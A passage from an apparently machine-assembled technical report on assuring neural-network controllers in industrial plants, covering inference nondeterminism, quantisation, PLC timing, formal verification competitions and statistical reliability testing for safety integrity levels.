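Parallel hardware can change the order in which numbers are added. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many cores, and if each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, that order depends on when each core finishes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejects this common explanation for why language models' outputs vary. The software that runs language models rarely adds numbers this way, and a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives identical results.

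Thinking Machines Lab identifies batching as the main cause. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides the sums differently depending on the size of the group, so the same request is rounded differently when the server is busy. *DiFR* (2025) points out that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks, other users' requests can also affect which sub-networks process it. A small network that runs alone on a plant controller avoids this problem because it handles one input at a time.

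Language models also have a deliberate source of randomness. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. These causes are specific and mostly removable, so they lend little support to Spring and Bawa's claim that all software is fundamentally probabilistic.

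### Language models at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero, which turns sampling off, and received 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the text may then diverge. The difference here is harmless, but an assistant advising plant operators could reach a similar near-tie between two actions.

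The laboratory then replaced the routines that add numbers with "batch-invariant" ones, which add in the same order however many requests are processed together. With these routines, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a first version of the new routines increased the time to answer 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55. A later version took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the original routines.

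Later work has reduced the overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for serving language models, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead in SGLang at about 34%. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% extra delay, using its own routines and fixed software on one generation of GPUs, and its outputs stayed identical while other work competed for the hardware. These percentages come from different models, machines and baselines, so they are not directly comparable. A single operation can slow down much more than the average. In *CoRun* (2026), batch-invariant matrix multiplication took up to 36.2 times as long as the standard kind.

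Other designs avoid the special routines. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the size and layout of the batch fixed so that ordinary routines add numbers in the same order each time. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text by the fast route, checks it and rolls back where the check fails, so its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable answers. *Vosti* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that an answer does not depend on how the server groups the requests.

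A plant assistant that answers a few hundred questions a day could easily tolerate any of these overheads. Lack of control over the system may be a bigger obstacle. Exact repeatability holds only while the model, software and device stay the same, and a plant that rents a model over the internet may not learn when its supplier changes one of them. Even with exact repeatability, an operator who rewords a question slightly may get different advice, because the input has changed.

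### The tested model and the installed model

Developers usually train a network on a powerful computer and convert it for the smaller device that will run it. The conversion often includes quantisation, which replaces 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers to save memory and time. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so it can represent temperatures between 0 and 200 °C only in steps of about 0.8 °C. The converter also quantises the weights and intermediate results, and it typically chooses the range of each intermediate result from a sample of calibration data. An extreme reading in that sample can widen the range and make every step larger.

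Teams commonly accept a converted model if its accuracy on held-out data matches the original's, but this check can miss changes in individual decisions. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image models and one text model with the documented settings of four widely used tools, then compared every decision with the original model's. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every decision. Among the 8-bit conversions of image models, the four that preserved accuracy still changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions. In the worst of these, accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because the conversion corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones.

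Two versions of one model, converted in the same way but with different calibration data, also disagreed with each other on 3.4% of images. An engineer who reruns the converter has therefore made a new model, even if the weights and settings have not changed. A new version of PyTorch changed no decisions, but one converter's default setting changed nine of 7,854 decisions in one model because it silently allowed a less precise form of 32-bit arithmetic.

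Results can also depend on the chip. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same 8-bit model file on different processors. Pairs that shared the same integer routines agreed on all 1,000 test images, while pairs with different routines agreed on 958 to 965. With 32-bit arithmetic, every pair that Shin measured agreed on all 1,000. Integer sums are exact in any order, so the differences come from the next step, where each routine rescales and rounds the result differently. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) found byte-identical results on two Arm chips that used different instructions, presumably because both rounded the same way. For a plant that installs two different chips so that one fault cannot disable both, Shin's result means that healthy channels may disagree, and the logic that compares them needs a tolerance.

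Some conversions make a model unusable. Shin gave a Qualcomm chip a model already in 8-bit form, and the chip ignored the supplied scaling factors. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, yet the model compiled and ran without an error message. A DEEPX chip rejected the same kind of file, which is safer.

An equivalence test catches both kinds of problem by running the original and installed models on the same inputs and comparing individual outputs. Choosing inputs that are hard to classify can make the test more sensitive. Before any conversion, Rane selected the 200 images on which the original model's two leading answers were closest, then flagged a conversion if it changed the decision on any of them. This caught all 40 versions of the image models that changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test set, and raised no false alarms on the 27 that changed none. One 8-bit version changed the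 decision on 51 of the selected images but on only 10 of 200 random ones.

The reactor's network produces a valve position rather than a choice between labels, so its engineers would need a tolerance, perhaps half a percentage point of valve opening. They should concentrate the test inputs near limits and where the valve position changes steeply, and include data from the edge of the operating envelope. They should also run both versions in closed loop, where small differences can accumulate. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) found more disagreement between original and quantised models when the data shifted away from the training conditions. In one case, quantisation changed accuracy by 0.04% on ordinary images of digits and by 0.78% on images with artificial fog.

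The simplest solution for this network is to leave it unquantised. Its 2,851 numbers take up about 11 kilobytes in 32-bit form, and 8-bit arithmetic does not always save time. Shin found that it made a model up to 2.1 times faster on processors with a suitable instruction and up to 1.8 times slower on those without it.

### The scan cycle and the slowest response

A PLC runs its program in repeated scan cycles, each lasting from reading the inputs to updating the outputs. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) gives typical cycle times of 1 to 100 milliseconds. A neural network in the program must share that time with the rest of the code. Zamora-Arranz and colleagues explain that if a Siemens S7-1500 exceeds its maximum cycle time, it enters a stop state that halts all its tasks. A slow network could therefore shut down the conventional control loops on the same PLC.

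Engineers need to know the worst-case execution time, which is the longest time the program can take for any input and hardware state. They can calculate an upper bound by analysing the program and the processor, or run the program many times and record the longest time. The recorded maximum may be shorter than the true worst case. Jitter is the variation in execution time between runs.

Published measurements cover very different devices. Doumanidis, Rajput and Maniatakos (2022), in *ICSML*, wrote networks in a standard PLC language so the networks could run without extra hardware. Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann (2025), in *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System*, used a network to keep a factory transport plate hovering. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) describes a kite controller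 deployed on a cheap microcontroller, and *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports tests of a controller on a simulated chemical reactor.

| Network | Hardware | Time per output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 inputs and 3 hidden units (Zamora-Arranz and colleagues) | Siemens S7-1516F PLC | 0.021 to 0.031 ms on average |
| Each added layer of 64 units (Doumanidis and colleagues) | WAGO PFC100 PLC | 1.09 ms on average |
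| Kite controller (*Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*) | Arm Cortex-M3 microcontroller | 32.1 ms on average, 33.0 ms at most |
| Reactor controller (*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*) | One processor thread | 0.59 ms on average, 1.85 ms at most |
| 2 layers of 256 units (Hartmann and colleagues) | Industrial PC | 0.137 ms at most |
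| 4 layers of 256 units (Hartmann and colleagues) | Industrial PC | 0.242 ms at most |
| 2 layers of 512 units (Hartmann and colleagues) | Industrial PC | 0.478 ms at most |

The cooled reactor's network would need one or two milliseconds at the WAGO controller's speed, which fits easily into a 100-millisecond cycle. The hovering plate's control cycle lasts only 0.25 milliseconds. The largest network is too slow for it, and the middle one leaves only 0.008 milliseconds for everything else. Hartmann and colleagues took each maximum from a million runs, which corresponds to only about four minutes of operation. Without the processor's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once, the same networks took seven to eight times as long, so a compiler setting can determine whether a controller meets its deadline.

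The network in the simulated reactor imitates model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step to find the best action. Some engineers want a network to avoid the time this takes. Solving the reactor's problem exactly took between 16 and 86 milliseconds, but the reactor needs a new setting only every 30 seconds, so either method is fast enough on the computer used. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), where the cycle is one millisecond, the exact method consistently missed the deadline and the network met it.

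A network that is too large for one scan cycle can run in parts. Doumanidis and colleagues split a small image-recognition network over successive 90-millisecond cycles on a development board. The cycles stayed on schedule, but each result took 1.17 seconds, so it described the plant's state 13 cycles earlier. They also ran an attack-detection network on a PLC that controlled a simulated desalination plant with a 100-millisecond cycle. Average fresh-water output was the same with and without the network. This is good evidence that the network did not disturb normal control, although an average could hide an occasional late cycle.

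Jitter often comes from the software around the network. *ANIRA* (2025), a study of real-time audio, found that every inference engine it tested broke real-time rules, for example by requesting memory during a calculation, which can take an unpredictable amount of time. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports the same problem in a control system for an experimental fusion reactor, whose developers wrote a program that reserves its memory before the network starts. GPUs also add jitter, which *MultiVic* (2025) attributes to their scheduling and to competition for shared memory. It proposes a processor with more predictable timing. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT Machine Learning offers further inference engine* (2021) describes a product that runs almost any AI model on an industrial PC, but in a separate process without hard real-time guarantees.

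A timing test has to cover the whole path from sensor to actuator. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) reports about 7 microseconds for a network that classifies electrical faults, and warns that this excludes communication and data preparation. In the kite study, the network and the program that estimates the kite's position together took at most 63 milliseconds, so the researchers simulated 1,388 flights with every command arriving 65 milliseconds late. The reactor's engineers could measure the longest delay while the PLC carries its heaviest normal load, add a margin, and simulate the control system with that delay.

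### What repeatability is worth

If the network is repeatable, engineers can record the inputs and internal state at the moment of a failure, replay them in a workshop and get the same wrong valve position. Regression tests, which repeat old tests after a change, are also much easier to interpret, because a new result on any of the 500 temperature histories must come from the change to the model or its software. If the component varied from run to run, the team would have to repeat each history many times and compare the averages.

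Repeatability does not show that an output is correct. Getting the same output a thousand times from one input still tests only that input, and the converted model whose accuracy fell to 0.5% could be perfectly repeatable. If the reactor's network opens the valve too little when the river reaches 24 °C, a repeatable version will make the same error every time the river reaches that temperature, in every reactor that uses the same copy.

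## Mathematical proof about neural networks and the plants they control

A proof can cover every input in a range, including those nobody thought to test, whereas a test checks only one input, or one temperature history, at a time. Engineers already prove properties of conventional control programs, and several of the difficulties they face also arise with neural networks.

### Proofs about conventional controller programs

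At GSI, a heavy-ion research centre in Darmstadt, a PLC program has to keep people out of areas with particle beams and radiation. The program has too many configurations to test exhaustively, so GSI asked CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to verify it formally. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego et al., 2025) describes the work. GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program and a separate CERN team checked it.

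The checking team used PLCverif, which CERN developed for its own plants and released as open-source software in September 2020 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022). PLCverif translates a program into a graph of steps and the conditions for moving between them, simplifies the graph, and passes it to a model checker. The model checker examines all the behaviour that the graph allows, sometimes only up to a chosen number of scan cycles. It either confirms a requirement or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that violates the requirement.

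The requirements included cause-and-effect matrices, which list the combinations of inputs that must switch each output, and state machines, which show when the system may change modes. They also included assertions, which can state that the program must never reach a certain state.

Across CERN's verification projects, including the one for GSI, the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement. The program did what the engineers wanted, but they had not written all of it down. In one simplified example, an output turns on under one requirement when a first signal arrives and turns off under another when a second signal arrives, but neither requirement covers both signals arriving together. In that case, the later statement in the PLC program overrides the earlier one, so the output depends on the order of the two statements. The projects also found program bugs and minor documentation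 errors.

Much of the effort at GSI went into modelling. Siemens hides the code of its ready-made functions, so the model checker could not analyse them and the team had to write its own version of each. One of them, which raises an error if a device fails to respond in time, took about 100 lines. The team checked it against six simulated timing diagrams of 25 cycles each. The proof about GSI's program depends on these replicas also matching the originals in situations that were not simulated.

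Newer tools are appearing, and *ESBMC-PLC+* presents one as a successor to PLCverif. But *Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments* (2025) finds that most work in this field analyses a single PLC program in isolation and neglects the physical plant. For example, a proof that a program opens the cooling valve at 150 °C does not establish that the vessel then cools.

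### Bounds, cases and solvers

*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, uses a general form for verification problems about a network on its own. Given a network N, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, the task is to prove that N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For the cooled reactor, X could contain every combination of readings with the vessel between 150 and 160 °C, and Y every valve opening of at least 80%. Any input in X that produces an output outside Y is a counterexample.

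A network with two ReLU units is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Suppose the engineers need to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the 1.5 limit. It allows for both units reaching 1 together, but the first reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0 and the second only when x₂ is 1.

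Case splitting considers each unit as either on (its sum is positive) or off. Within each case the network is an ordinary linear formula.

| First unit | Second unit | Formula for y | Highest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Off | On | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 1, so the limit of 1.5 holds. If the limit had been 0.9, the same calculation would have produced a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

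Linear bounds are a compromise between the two methods. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both units with this line gives y ≤ x₁ + 0.5, which is at most 1.5, just enough to prove the limit without splitting. This bound is tighter than the interval bound because it accounts for x₂ raising one unit's input while lowering the other's.

Solver-based methods search for a counterexample. For a unit with input z between −1 and 1 and output h, engineers can write the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ a and h ≤ z + 1 − a, where a is a switch that must be 0 or 1. Setting a to 1 forces h to equal z, and setting it to 0 forces h to be 0. The solver looks for inputs and switch settings that satisfy all the constraints and make y greater than 1.5. If it proves that none exist, the limit holds.

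Splitting every unit of a larger network is impractical because the number of on-off patterns grows exponentially with the number of units. Leading tools therefore use branch and bound, which calculates linear bounds first and splits only where the bounds are too loose. These tools can split the range of an input instead of a unit, which suits networks with few inputs. Linear bounds alone are sound (they never prove a false statement) but incomplete (they can fail to prove a true one). Given enough time, branch and bound can settle many of the remaining problems.

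### The 2026 network verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares these tools every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, which had between about a hundred and 138 million parameters. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds per problem for a sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image network.

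The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool, which searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting the problem into cases, settled 46%, so an engineer without specialist knowledge can resolve many of these problems.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some problems for the largest network let only one pixel of an image vary. By contrast, when the organisers prepared one set of 10,000 problems for a single image classifier, α,β-CROWN left 14% unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. The benchmark most like the reactor's network has 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 units. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the 2026 limit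 was 116 seconds. The reactor's network has four inputs and 100 units, so its size should not be an obstacle. But the overall success rate of 94% doesn't predict the result for a new plant network, because the competitors voted on which benchmarks entered the main track.

Verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim of proof is harder to detect. Ladner and colleagues therefore want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, engineers can run two independently written tools and investigate any disagreement.

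One candidate for a second tool is Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It came second in the competition, settling 3,108 problems with no recorded incorrect answers. This result shows that AI-written verification software can already match most tools that specialists have developed over several years.

### From the network to the closed loop

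A proof about the network alone does not cover how the reactor's temperature responds, as a simplified example shows. Let e be the difference in degrees between the vessel's temperature and its set point. Suppose that e grows by 20% in each control cycle without correction, and that the network applies a cooling correction u = 0.7e. After one cycle the difference is 1.2e − 0.7e = 0.5e, so it halves every cycle. From the network alone, engineers could prove that u stays between −0.7 and 0.7 whenever e is between −1 and 1, but this proof would not include the 20% growth needed to calculate the next temperature.

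Suppose a more reactive feedstock makes e grow by 80% in each cycle instead of 20%. The next difference becomes 1.8e − 0.7e = 1.1e, and the temperature runs away. The proof about u is still valid because the network has not changed, so proving the reactor safe also requires a model of the plant.

Let x stand for all the quantities that describe the plant's condition, known as its state variables, and let f be the plant model. The next state is f(x, N(x)). The reachable set R₀ contains every possible starting state, and each later set follows from the one before:

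Rₜ₊₁ = { f(x, N(x)) : x in Rₜ }.

The plant is safe up to time T if none of the sets from R₀ to R_T contains an unsafe state. In the example, the sets shrink from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5], then to [−0.25, 0.25], and so on.

Exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so tools enclose them in larger, simpler ones. The excess can build up quickly. If a tool used separate intervals for 1.2e and 0.7e, it would ignore that both depend on the same e and calculate a range of −1.9 to 1.9 °C after one cycle. After ten cycles, its bound on the error would be about 613 °C, although the true error is below 0.001 °C. More advanced tools track the relationship between the plant's state and the network's output, as linear bounds do inside a network.

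Reachable sets normally cover a limited period. If the reactor's network acts once a second, an hour of operation takes 3,600 steps. A barrier function can prove safety for unlimited time. It is a function B with these properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B(f(x, N(x))) ≤ 0 as well.

The plant therefore starts on the safe side of the barrier, and no step can take it across. If the plant in the example starts within 1 °C of the set point and any error above 10 °C is unsafe, B(e) = e² − 25 is a valid barrier. Any error of up to 5 °C becomes at most 2.5 °C in the next cycle, so the error never exceeds 5 °C.

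A Lyapunov function proves that the plant settles at its set point. It is a continuous function V that equals 0 at the set point x* and is positive everywhere else. At every other state in a region of the form V(x) ≤ c, it must also satisfy

V(f(x, N(x))) < V(x).

V works like a measure of distance from the set point that shrinks with every step. In the example, V(e) = e² falls to a quarter of its value in each cycle. If a model describes the plant in continuous time, V's rate of change must be negative.

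Finding such functions for large networks and complicated plants is still difficult, according to Fink and colleagues. Checking a proposed function is often easier, because engineers can combine the controller, the plant model and the function into one network and use the tools from VNN-COMP. The competition included safety certificates of this kind for systems with two to six state variables. Another benchmark concerned the stability of a small drone, but replaced its equations of motion with a neural network that approximates them. A proof about the approximation applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

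### Results for closed loops

The ARCH-COMP competition has a category for plants controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 systems, including cars, aircraft and pendulums. The equations of each plant were known, and the systems had up to 12 state variables. No network had more than a thousand units, and the requirements covered between 0.4 and 40 seconds of operation.

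The 12 systems gave 23 separate problems. Between them, the tools settled 21, 14 by proof and seven by finding a violation. The category does not rank the tools, but their results and running times differ widely.

| System | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proved in 4 s | Proved in 0.6 s | Proved in 4 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | Undecided | Proved in 67 s | Proved in 825 s |
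| Drone | 12 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Robot, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Undecided |
| Robot, robust training | 4 | 6 s | Proved in 2 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

Spacecraft docking remained unsolved, even though the plant's equations are simple and simulations suggest that the controller works. The difficulty is a speed limit that is a nonlinear function of distance. The other unsolved problem was balancing a pole on a cart, with a controller that acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds. CORA verified this controller only for a smaller range of starting states. The sets that enclose the system's possible states can grow more over a long sequence of control steps.

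The two versions of the robot show that the training method can make a proof much easier. The robust version was trained on sets of possible states instead of single states, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the ordinary one. A team that expects to need a proof should therefore plan for it before training the network.

The results also depend on details of the plant model. The single pendulum's controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. Three tools modelled it this way and proved that it meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, modelled the controller as responding continuously and found a violation. Both results are correct, because the tools analysed different systems. A plant engineer has to make sure that the timing in the proof matches the PLC's scan cycle.

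### A cooling-tower network in PLC code

CERN has tried these methods on a network meant for the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, studied a preliminary version written in the language of a Siemens PLC. The network takes three temperatures and chooses one of three operating modes and a fan speed, using four hidden layers of eight units. It imitates model predictive control, which needs too much memory and computing power for such a PLC.

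One requirement was that the fan run at 60% to 100% of full speed in ventilation mode. The tools found temperatures at which the network violates this, and Siemens' PLC simulator reproduced the fault. The network also failed a requirement that it stay in ventilation mode when all temperatures rise. The network passed a check for numerical overflow.

In other checks, the team searched for temperatures that would lead the network to choose each operating mode, since a mode it can never choose would probably indicate a design error. Such checks help engineers discover that a network, or its specification, differs from what they intended.

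PLCverif took 41 minutes to check the fan-speed requirement, and Z3, a general-purpose solver, took 17. The specialised network verifier nnenum needed less than a second for each property it could handle, but the team first had to translate the weights, drop the network's final calculation and split the network in two. As a result, they could not use nnenum to check requirements that involve both the mode and the fan speed. PLCverif was slow but worked on the PLC code itself, with the PLC's number formats. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommend using PLCverif as far as possible, then switching to a network verifier and replaying any counterexamples in a simulator.

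Exhaustive testing was a strong alternative to proof. With each temperature rounded to a tenth of a degree, there were only 273,921 possible combinations of inputs, and testing all of them against every requirement took 288 seconds. If the controller rounds its inputs in the same way, this test is as conclusive as a proof about the network. But testing time rises steeply as inputs are added. At the same speed, a fourth input with 100 possible values would extend the test to eight hours, and a fifth to more than a month.

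The study does not show how a verified network performs in service. An undated CERN presentation, *BE ICS activities*, describes the network as not yet deployed. The requirements also covered only the network's outputs, and the study left the behaviour of the whole cooling system for later work.

### Controller programs written by language models

A language model can write a control program instead of controlling the plant itself. The program is ordinary code that runs without the model. The model may write a different program each time it is asked, but once engineers save one, they can review, test and model-check it like a program written by a person. If the model checker finds a counterexample, they can give it to the language model and ask for a correction.

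This makes AI-written code much easier to verify than a neural network doing the same job. For example, a model checker can quickly prove that a conventional program will always open the reactor's valve to at least 80% when the vessel is above 150 °C and warming rapidly.

The proof still misses errors that the requirement doesn't rule out. If the language model writes 15 °C instead of 150 °C, the valve opens to 80% above 150 °C, as required, but also during every normal start-up. The program passes the proof but overcools the reactor. To catch the error, the engineers need a second requirement that limits the valve opening at lower temperatures. The first requirement is incomplete in the same way as those CERN found most often in programs written by people.

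The risk grows if the same language model writes both the program and the formal requirements, because the same misunderstanding can appear in both and the proof will succeed despite it. GSI and CERN reduced this risk by giving requirements, programming and verification to separate teams. A plant that uses AI to write code can keep the same separation by having its process engineers write or approve the requirements before they see the program.

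### The assumptions behind a proof

Every proof about a closed loop depends on a plant model, which may be wrong. Engineers can therefore prove safety for a range of models. In the temperature example, suppose they know only that the uncorrected error grows by between 0% and 60% per cycle. With the network's correction, between 30% and 90% of the error remains after each cycle, so it always shrinks. The same proof can include unpredictable disturbances. In the original example, a disturbance of up to 1 °C per cycle would turn an error of 5 °C into at most 3.5 °C, so the barrier at 5 °C still holds.

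This handles small modelling errors well, but someone has to justify the range using measurements from the plant, and fouling or a new feedstock can make those measurements out of date. At 70% growth per cycle, the error no longer shrinks and the proof fails. A runtime monitor can compare each measured temperature with the model's prediction and switch to the fallback controller when the two differ too much.

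The safe set may be wrong too. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that deriving safety specifications for a learned component can be difficult. Fink and colleagues add that process engineers, safety engineers and specialists in formal methods use different terms and often misunderstand one another. Formal verification cannot reveal a hazard that nobody has considered, but it helps somewhat, because writing a requirement precisely exposes ambiguities and counterexamples show engineers consequences they had not foreseen.

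Sensor errors are easier to include in a proof if they are small. If the temperature reading in the example can be wrong by up to 1 °C, the correction can be wrong by up to 0.7 °C. An error of 5 °C then becomes at most 3.2 °C, and the barrier holds again. But if the sensor sticks at the set point, the network applies no correction, and an error of 1 °C grows past 10 °C in 13 cycles. No proof about this network can remove that danger, because the network receives no information about the true temperature. The reactor therefore needs the independent high-temperature trip, with its own sensor.

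Many verification methods also assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. VNN-COMP's organisers changed their rules in 2026 because of this problem. Previously, they accepted counterexamples whose inputs fell slightly outside the allowed limits, so one tool could prove a requirement while another received credit for refuting it. Inputs must now satisfy the limits exactly. A tool still receives points if its counterexample's output falls short of violating the requirement by up to 0.0001, since rounding could explain the gap, but the organisers do not count that result against a tool that found a proof.

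To allow for rounding error in a plant, engineers can calculate the largest possible error and prove a slightly stricter limit, such as 1.49 instead of 1.5. Some tools account for rounding directly, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor and PLCverif, which analyses the PLC's own arithmetic. In each case, the proof must cover the network as installed, after any conversion to 8-bit numbers.

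Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot achieve provable guarantees for systems with learned components, and that engineers should aim for statistical guarantees instead. One of their reasons is that verification does not scale to large networks. This is still a serious objection for networks that interpret camera images or language, but it is weak for the reactor, whose network is smaller than many that tools now verify in minutes. Another reason is uncertainty about the environment, which also affects the reactor. A proof can establish that the network keeps the vessel safe while the river stays below 24 °C and the sensors are accurate to 1 °C, but estimating how often those conditions fail requires data from the plant.

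## Statistical testing and the number of tests a safety claim needs

Statistical testing estimates how often a component fails by trying it on a sample of the conditions it will meet in service. It applies even to a network that always gives the same output for the same input, because the outside world supplies the inputs unpredictably, as Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a network's probability of failure on demand is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which it errs. Tests can therefore, in principle, support or refute a claim to a SIL defined by probability of failure on demand.

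### Tests without a failure

Suppose the cooled reactor's owner wants to add a second network as a safety function, to recognise the start of a thermal runaway and stop the feed. Let p be this runaway detector's probability of failure on demand. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector that fails on 1% of demands has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, so 100 passes are weak evidence that p is below 1%.

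To claim a failure probability below p with confidence C, engineers choose n so that a detector exactly at the limit would pass every test with a probability of at most 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

Showing with 95% confidence that a component's probability of failure per demand is below p takes about 3/p tests without a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives rounded values of this number for each safety integrity level (SIL).

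| Claimed probability of failure on demand | SIL whose upper limit this is | Tests with no failure, 95% confidence | Tests with no failure, 99% confidence | Tests with one failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 1 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| Below 0.01 | 2 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| Below 0.001 | 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| Below 0.0001 | 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

The 95% means that a detector no better than the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. The probability that this particular detector meets the claim also depends on what the engineers knew about it before testing.

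The last column allows for one failure, which raises the number of tests by more than half. The team has to decide before testing whether to allow a failure. If it plans 299 tests, sees one failure and only then extends the series to 473, a detector that fails on 1% of demands has a 7.6% chance of being accepted instead of 5%.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recommend against restarting the count from zero after repairing a fault, citing earlier work by Littlewood and Wright. It is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. In their example, 4,602 demands without a failure justify a 99% probability that the software will handle the next 46. After one failure, the required total rises to 9,229 demands. This caution suits neural networks because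 retraining can have side effects.

The detector also can't use up all the dangerous failures permitted for its safety function. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes giving an AI component's errors a share of them. If the sensor and shut-off valve account for 0.008 of a SIL 2 limit of 0.01, the detector has to stay below 0.002, and showing that it does takes 1,497 tests without a failure.

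### Hours of continuous control

For continuous control, let λ be the rate of dangerous failures per hour. If this rate is constant, the chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), and the required time is

T ≥ −ln(1 − C) / λ.

| Claimed dangerous failures per hour | SIL whose upper limit this is | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Years for one plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 |
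| Below 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 342 |
| Below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| Below 10⁻⁸ | 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |

Braband and Schäbe ask for 3 × 10⁶ hours even for SIL 1, ten times the figure here, and note that such totals are hard to accumulate in practice. Running the same model at many plants shortens the time needed. A hundred plants could together reach the SIL 3 figure in 34 years, provided their operating conditions match those of the plant in question.

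The reactor's cooling network must cause no more than one demand a year on the high-temperature trip, which is a much easier target. By the same formula, three years of operation without a demand support a rate below one a year at 95% confidence. Three identical reactors could provide that evidence in one year.

### The argument against testing for very high reliability

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a 10-hour mission. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

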